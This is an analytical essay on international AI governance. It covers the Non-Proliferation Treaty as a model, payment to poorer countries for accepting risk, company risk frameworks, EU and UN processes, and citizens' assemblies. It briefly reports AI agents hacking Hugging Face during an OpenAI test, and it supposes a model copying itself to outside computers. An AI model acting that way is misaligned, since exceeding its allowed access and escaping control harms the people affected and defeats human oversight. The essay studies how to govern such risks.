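The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known agreement to exchange access to a technology for restraint in its use. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

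Restraint has been the most successful part of the treaty. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine had them in 2025. The treaty was not the only reason, because military alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries. It also failed in some cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

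The benefits have been less even. Only about 30 countries had nuclear power stations in 2025, and none was a low-income country. Some poorer members have, however, received help with cancer treatment and crop breeding. In 2008, nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on trade with countries outside the treaty's inspection system, which gave India access without the promise that others had made.

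Access can also spread the danger. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The promise to disarm has disappointed many members. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly because the United States and Russia cut their Cold War arsenals. But none of the five powers has given up its weapons. In 2017, frustrated countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

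An AI treaty that copied this bargain would demand restraint from the wrong countries. Belmar can't build frontier AI, so its promise not to would hardly reduce the risk. Arden is the country that needs to hold back. The closest parallel to a promise from Arden is the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, which has been the hardest part of the nuclear treaty to enforce. Belmar would do better with a deal that let inspectors check from the start whether Arden was keeping to its own limits.

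### Whether payment exploits poverty

By Jones's formula, an American would want about $240 a year to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, while someone living on a tenth as much would accept the same risk for about $15, one-sixteenth of that amount. On those figures, Belmar's $500 is already more than enough.

In 1991, a World Bank memo signed by the bank's chief economist, Lawrence Summers, used similar reasoning to argue for moving polluting industries to low-wage countries. It caused outrage when it leaked, and Summers said it was meant to be ironic.

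The objection to such deals is that people in Belmar accept the money only because they are poor. Arden takes advantage of their poverty to get their agreement for less than it would have to pay its own citizens. This can be wrong even if they end up better off. A boat owner who demands a drowning man's house in return for rescuing him still wrongs him, even though the man is better off for being rescued.

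One reply is that refusing the money would hurt the people the objection is meant to protect. This reply is especially persuasive when the risk is shared. A village that turns down payment for a toxic waste dump at least avoids the waste, but Belmar would still face the danger from Arden's AI and would lose the $15.

But this reply only justifies taking the money, not treating taking it as consent. If your neighbour is going to store explosives in the basement whether or not you agree, you may as well accept $15 from him, but he can't then claim that you gave him permission.

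Another reply is that only the size of the payment is unfair. Arden could pay everyone the same amount for the same danger. At $240 per person, this would cost $24 billion a year in Belmar instead of $1.5 billion. If the hazard were local, a higher price might drive the factory and its jobs elsewhere. Arden cannot move a risk that everyone shares, so it could lower the bill only by making AI safer or refusing to pay.

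Arden could also provide access without conditions, then ask people in Belmar how much risk they would accept. Their answer would be better evidence of what they want, because they would not lose a clinic by saying no. But Arden would have to give them something it couldn't easily take back, such as training or local computers. It would also have less reason to be generous if it could no longer get their agreement in return.

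### What groups in the Global South ask for

Some organisations in poorer countries explicitly ask for AI's benefits to be shared. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wants governance that helps everyone share the benefits and is not decided by a few large economies. It also warns that countries may come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data.

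Others reject the idea that rich countries have benefits to offer in return for acceptance. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) says that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports that the two coalitions say they have 45 and 26 member organisations.

In the full text, published by the African digital-policy organisation CIPESA (2026), the coalitions argue that communities in the South already supply the AI industry with poorly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They call this "extractivism" and want it to end. On this view, these communities are owed a share of the gains, and Arden can't offer it in exchange for their consent to a new danger.

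The coalitions want AI development to follow the precautionary principle. They call for a worldwide moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including AI-driven spyware and autonomous weapons. They also want a binding treaty on the conduct of multinational companies and a public computing network that researchers in developing countries could use. They call the network a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory.

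The coalitions also demand "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements that gives every country duties but rich countries more. For AI, they want global commitments to pay for locally led infrastructure and models in the South. The climate record suggests they should ask for firm deadlines. In 2009, rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they first reached that figure in 2022, largely through loans.

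The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also lists strong protection for workers. CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* reports that the alliance wants agreed red lines for uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy and social well-being.

Rich and powerful countries disagree about how much of AI's benefits to share. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) contrasts the American government's aim of preserving its dominance through deregulation with China's stated vision of equal rights and shared benefits. Such a vision is easy to state, and China also has a commercial interest in supplying AI to poorer countries.

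The coalitions don't necessarily speak for most people in the South. Nobody elected them, and their claim that AI's current direction "is not working for the majority" is much gloomier than the views pollsters find in Nigeria or India. But these views can be consistent, because a Nigerian who enjoys using a chatbot may still think foreign companies have too much power over it.

The joint statement is mainly about harms that people already experience and who holds power over the technology. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. If Arden offered the statement's authors cheaper chatbots in return for a looser limit on catastrophic risk, that would not change who holds this power.

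## Who sets the limit now, and the proposals to change it

The companies that build frontier AI now hold most of the power to set the limit on its risk. Each decides which dangers to test for, which results would be alarming, and which safeguards would make a model safe enough to release. California and the European Union make companies explain these decisions, but neither has set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

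### Limits that companies set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they reduced it. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. They also agreed to consult trusted outsiders on the thresholds, including their "home governments" where appropriate. Under a promise like this, Arden's companies might consult Arden's government, but they would have no reason to consult Belmar's.

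OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two such thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has "Critical" capability if it could create a new route to such harm. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. A group of employees advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

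These thresholds describe what a model can do, not how much risk remains after safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to make a virus. If safeguards stop 99% of them, ten still get the help they wanted. If safeguards stop 99.9%, one does. OpenAI's leaders have to judge which is good enough, and in doing so they choose a risk limit for everyone.

Companies can also change their own rules. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to check first that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more careful than the rival. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to revise its positions as it learns more, and promises to explain when, how and why its principles change. People in Belmar would learn about a change this way but couldn't prevent it.

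OpenAI also expects periods when it will have to work with governments and international agencies on serious safety problems before going further. As long as this is only a company principle, the company decides when such a period begins.

The British government has a small part in these decisions. Its AI Security Institute has tested American companies' models before release, with the companies' agreement. It can warn a company about a flaw but can't stop the release.

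### Rules in California and Europe

A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Companies still choose their own thresholds, and the state can fine them for breaking their own rules.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. It gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta refused. Signatories follow roughly these steps:

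1. Identify the systemic risks, which must include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. State acceptance criteria for each risk, usually as measurable levels of capability, and justify them.
3. Test the model and compare the results with the criteria, leaving a safety margin for error.
4. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.
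5. Report all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Each company states its own criteria, so two companies could accept different levels of the same danger. One might in effect accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and another 1 in 100,000, and both would comply if the AI Office found their reasoning adequate. The AI Office could push the first company towards the stricter figure, but it has no official number to enforce.

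Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore their duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and it can order a model off the European market. But as with Belmar's ban on Arden's systems, Europeans would still share the risk if the company built the model elsewhere.

People outside Europe helped write the Code. About 1,000 participants, including foreign companies and academics, commented on drafts, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, chaired a working group. But they took part as experts or interested parties and did not represent their countries. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the European market, so Belmar benefits only if companies use the same safeguards everywhere. They may well do so for dangers that arise during training, since a company trains a model once for all its customers.

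### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. His November essay outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and a slower pace of frontier AI development.

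Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting American states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Californians would therefore elect two legislatures that could tighten the limit, while Nigerians would elect none, though their government might join the democratic countries' talks.

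Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", but different people may take that phrase, like "low", to mean different figures.

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei announces that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He calls this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay makes the model safer, people everywhere benefit, but Anthropic alone chose its length and can decide alone when to start again.

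In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If safety research needed five more years and the lead were one year, the other four would have to come from an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate such an agreement, and resume slowly only if China were determined to race.

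The two men disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two is enough, American law might achieve most of what Amodei wants, and other countries would benefit without being consulted. If it takes a decade, the American government can't keep the risk low even for its own citizens without China's help.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

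OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives eight possible next words equal probability has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives only four words equal probability has a perplexity of 4. Companies could easily compare this figure, but it measures a model's skill, not how dangerous the model is.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The educator Stephen Downes reads OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. That is too harsh if companies really have to prove their safeguards before moving on, but close to the truth if they also judge the proof.

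OpenAI's Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The company's leaders took a similar view in 2023, writing in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, though they admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this. By September 2026 the company had become more specific about the role of governments. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* outlines national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting. One section is headed "The United States should lead", which could mean bringing other countries into the discussions or choosing the standards for them.

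The American public has had little influence over the pace of AI development so far. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 55% to 77% of American adults in five national polls thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, which probably explains part of the range. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins".

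### What the United Nations can decide

Nearly every country has a voice at the United Nations, but the UN's new bodies for AI can't set limits for developers.

| Body or meeting | What it can do | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess the evidence, without prescribing policy | 40 experts from every region |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026 | Discuss policy; the co-chairs then summarise the discussion | Governments, companies, academics and civil society |
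| General Assembly, September 2026 | Let leaders state their positions and recruit allies | All member states |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | Call on countries to start talks | Governments, UN officials and companies |

The Geneva meeting was the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance, its co-chair Egriselda López told Global Issues. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Their diplomats could now question American and Chinese officials directly, though neither the United States nor China had to change anything in response.

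*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the General Assembly's opening week in September. It is a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules. The scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

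That week, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also briefed the Security Council, the only UN body that could in principle impose a binding limit on every country. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so any limit would need the consent of the two countries that build most frontier AI. Even if Belmar won a two-year seat on the Council, it could not pass a limit that either of them opposed.

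### Bridgetown and access to markets

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that can't afford to do this themselves. The call doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so any follow-up will fall to his successor.

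Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. She wants a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she would make it a condition of buying them. The switch would help if a model used by Barbadian banks malfunctioned, but it would not stop a dangerous model running abroad.

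French President Emmanuel Macron suggested a condition that might reach further, requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Aguirre also wants countries to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

Whether this works depends on how much revenue the companies would lose by leaving. A company would pay for a safeguard that costs 5% of its revenue if the countries demanding it supplied 30% of that revenue, but would leave if they supplied only 2%. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and could do little alone, but a large group of countries could influence how companies build their models as well as how they sell them.

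### An experiment on what people want from regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether people's preferences match the approaches their governments have chosen. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. The survey company recruited people online to match each population by age, gender and education.

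Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices. After reading about the benefits and risks, each participant made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

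People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also favoured governments over firms and international over national rules, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the comparisons both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, people must have preferred safety by roughly 60% to 40% to produce an average gap of 12 points. The same calculation gives about 53% to 47% for governments over firms, and for international over national rules.

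| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
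| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leaned towards safety, but possibly by chance | Governments | National |

People in the two countries that build most frontier AI were the least interested in international rules. This may be because their own governments can already regulate the companies, while people elsewhere need an international agreement to have any influence. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly suggest that the answers reflect each country's competitive position. But Americans had no clear preference, so a president who signed a treaty would not obviously be defying them.

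Support for international rules was strongest on questions about warfare, the subject in the experiment where harm most obviously crosses borders. People might feel the same about catastrophic risk, but the researchers did not ask about it. They also did not ask how much innovation people would give up for safety, so the answers don't measure risk tolerance.

People with high incomes, university education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Most diplomats, executives and officials belong to this group, so delegates to a summit could be less cautious than the people they represent, even if every country took part.

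### A citizens' assembly for the world

A citizens' assembly replaces the delegates with people chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, question experts and discuss what to do. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a worldwide assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. It builds on *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), which drew on traditions such as Swiss open-air meetings and Indian village assemblies.

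The new essay starts from the puzzle that the heads of several leading AI companies say they want to slow down, yet none can safely do so alone. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but hunters will take it if they doubt the others will stay.

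Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. With one rival, a company should slow down if it sees more than a 40% chance that the rival will too. With five rivals who decide independently, it needs to be about 83% sure that each will slow down, because a single company that keeps racing spoils the agreement. Assuring these companies that the others will slow down matters more than threatening to punish those that don't.

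Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires inspections and a witness whom everyone believes. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the inspections, but a rival government has little reason to trust their findings, because the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they use. An assembly that represented humanity's diversity might be a more credible witness.

This works only if the players prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If Arden valued a lead over its rivals at 12 instead of 4, it would race even if it were certain they would slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that a lead is worth less than this because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely will not agree, and Trump's remark about winning suggests that his government thinks this way.

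### How an assembly could be chosen and what it could do

A worldwide assembly on climate change in 2021 showed that members of a global assembly can be chosen by lottery. Its organisers picked 100 points on a map at random, giving more populated areas a higher chance. Local groups found several candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose 100 people who roughly matched the world's population by age, gender and education.

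If an AI assembly used the same method, about 18 of its 100 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Barbados would have about a 1-in-300 chance of getting a member. The method treats people equally, but the US government would feel little obligation to follow an assembly with four American members.

According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, members of a citizens' assembly could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, or review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. They might decide, for example, that a company must shut down a model that copies itself to outside computers, without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous.

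A small assembly would be less suited to choosing an exact risk limit. In the world of five countries, the cautious countries C and E have 50.4% of the people. A random group of 100 would be about as likely as not to have a majority from those two countries, so the median limit could be either 0.5% or 3%. Discussion might bring members' views closer together, but a different 100 people might still settle on a different number.

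No assembly could bind Arden unless Arden's government or companies agreed. When an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended allowing abortion in 2017, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change the following year. The world has no parliament or electorate that could turn an assembly's advice into law this way. The climate assembly presented its declaration at a UN conference, and governments were free to ignore it.

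Countries could give a similar declaration more force by promising in a treaty to follow it, or at least to explain publicly why they would not. More modestly, the campaigners at Citizens' Track on AI want to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of the UN's Dialogue. In July 2026 they published recommendations for its next meeting. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a similar option, in which the conclusions of regional panels would feed into scientific reports and summits. These panels could influence what governments discuss without any government giving up power.

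### What people concluded when they discussed AI

Several organisations have already brought people from different countries together to discuss AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held online discussions with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Majorities in each country thought AI's effect had been positive. Majorities were also willing to let chatbots seem human or use past conversations, as long as users knew about it.

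The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has held regular online dialogues with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Participants tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with its existing rules, and the company changed some of those they disagreed with.

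None of these projects appears to have asked how much catastrophic risk people would accept. In two of them, companies chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers. The results show that ordinary people can reach conditional judgements about AI, such as allowing a practice if users know about it. Setting a risk limit also takes a conditional judgement, but a much harder one, because it involves tiny probabilities and enormous harms.

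### Objections to an assembly

People outside a few countries might not raise AI safety at all, according to *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*. If an assembly set its own agenda, it might spend most of its time on jobs and fraud. The organisers could put catastrophe on the agenda, but critics could then accuse them of steering the result. The organisers would also choose the experts, and that choice could matter, because an hour of argument at the Harvard event changed many people's estimates of extinction risk.

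The same source warns that a premature verdict could do lasting damage. If a world assembly on the environment had met in the early 1970s, it might have put air pollution first and left climate change for later, and governments could then have cited its verdict for years. An AI assembly would need to meet again as the evidence changed, which would make it more expensive.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects to the emphasis on random selection and short periods of discussion, and calls for more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Trade unions, parties and campaign groups can keep up pressure for years after an assembly has disbanded. A government that ignored an assembly of 100 randomly selected people would face no strike and lose no votes. An assembly would probably have more influence if such groups took up its conclusions,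 as campaigners on both sides did in Ireland.

There may also be too little time. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes the ideal as face-to-face discussions in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and local referendums, but doubts that the world has the few years this would take. The 2021 climate assembly met online for about 11 weeks, nearly twice the length of Anthropic's delay. An assembly that started only when a dangerous model was ready would probably finish after the model's release, so it would have to agree beforehand on what should stop a release.
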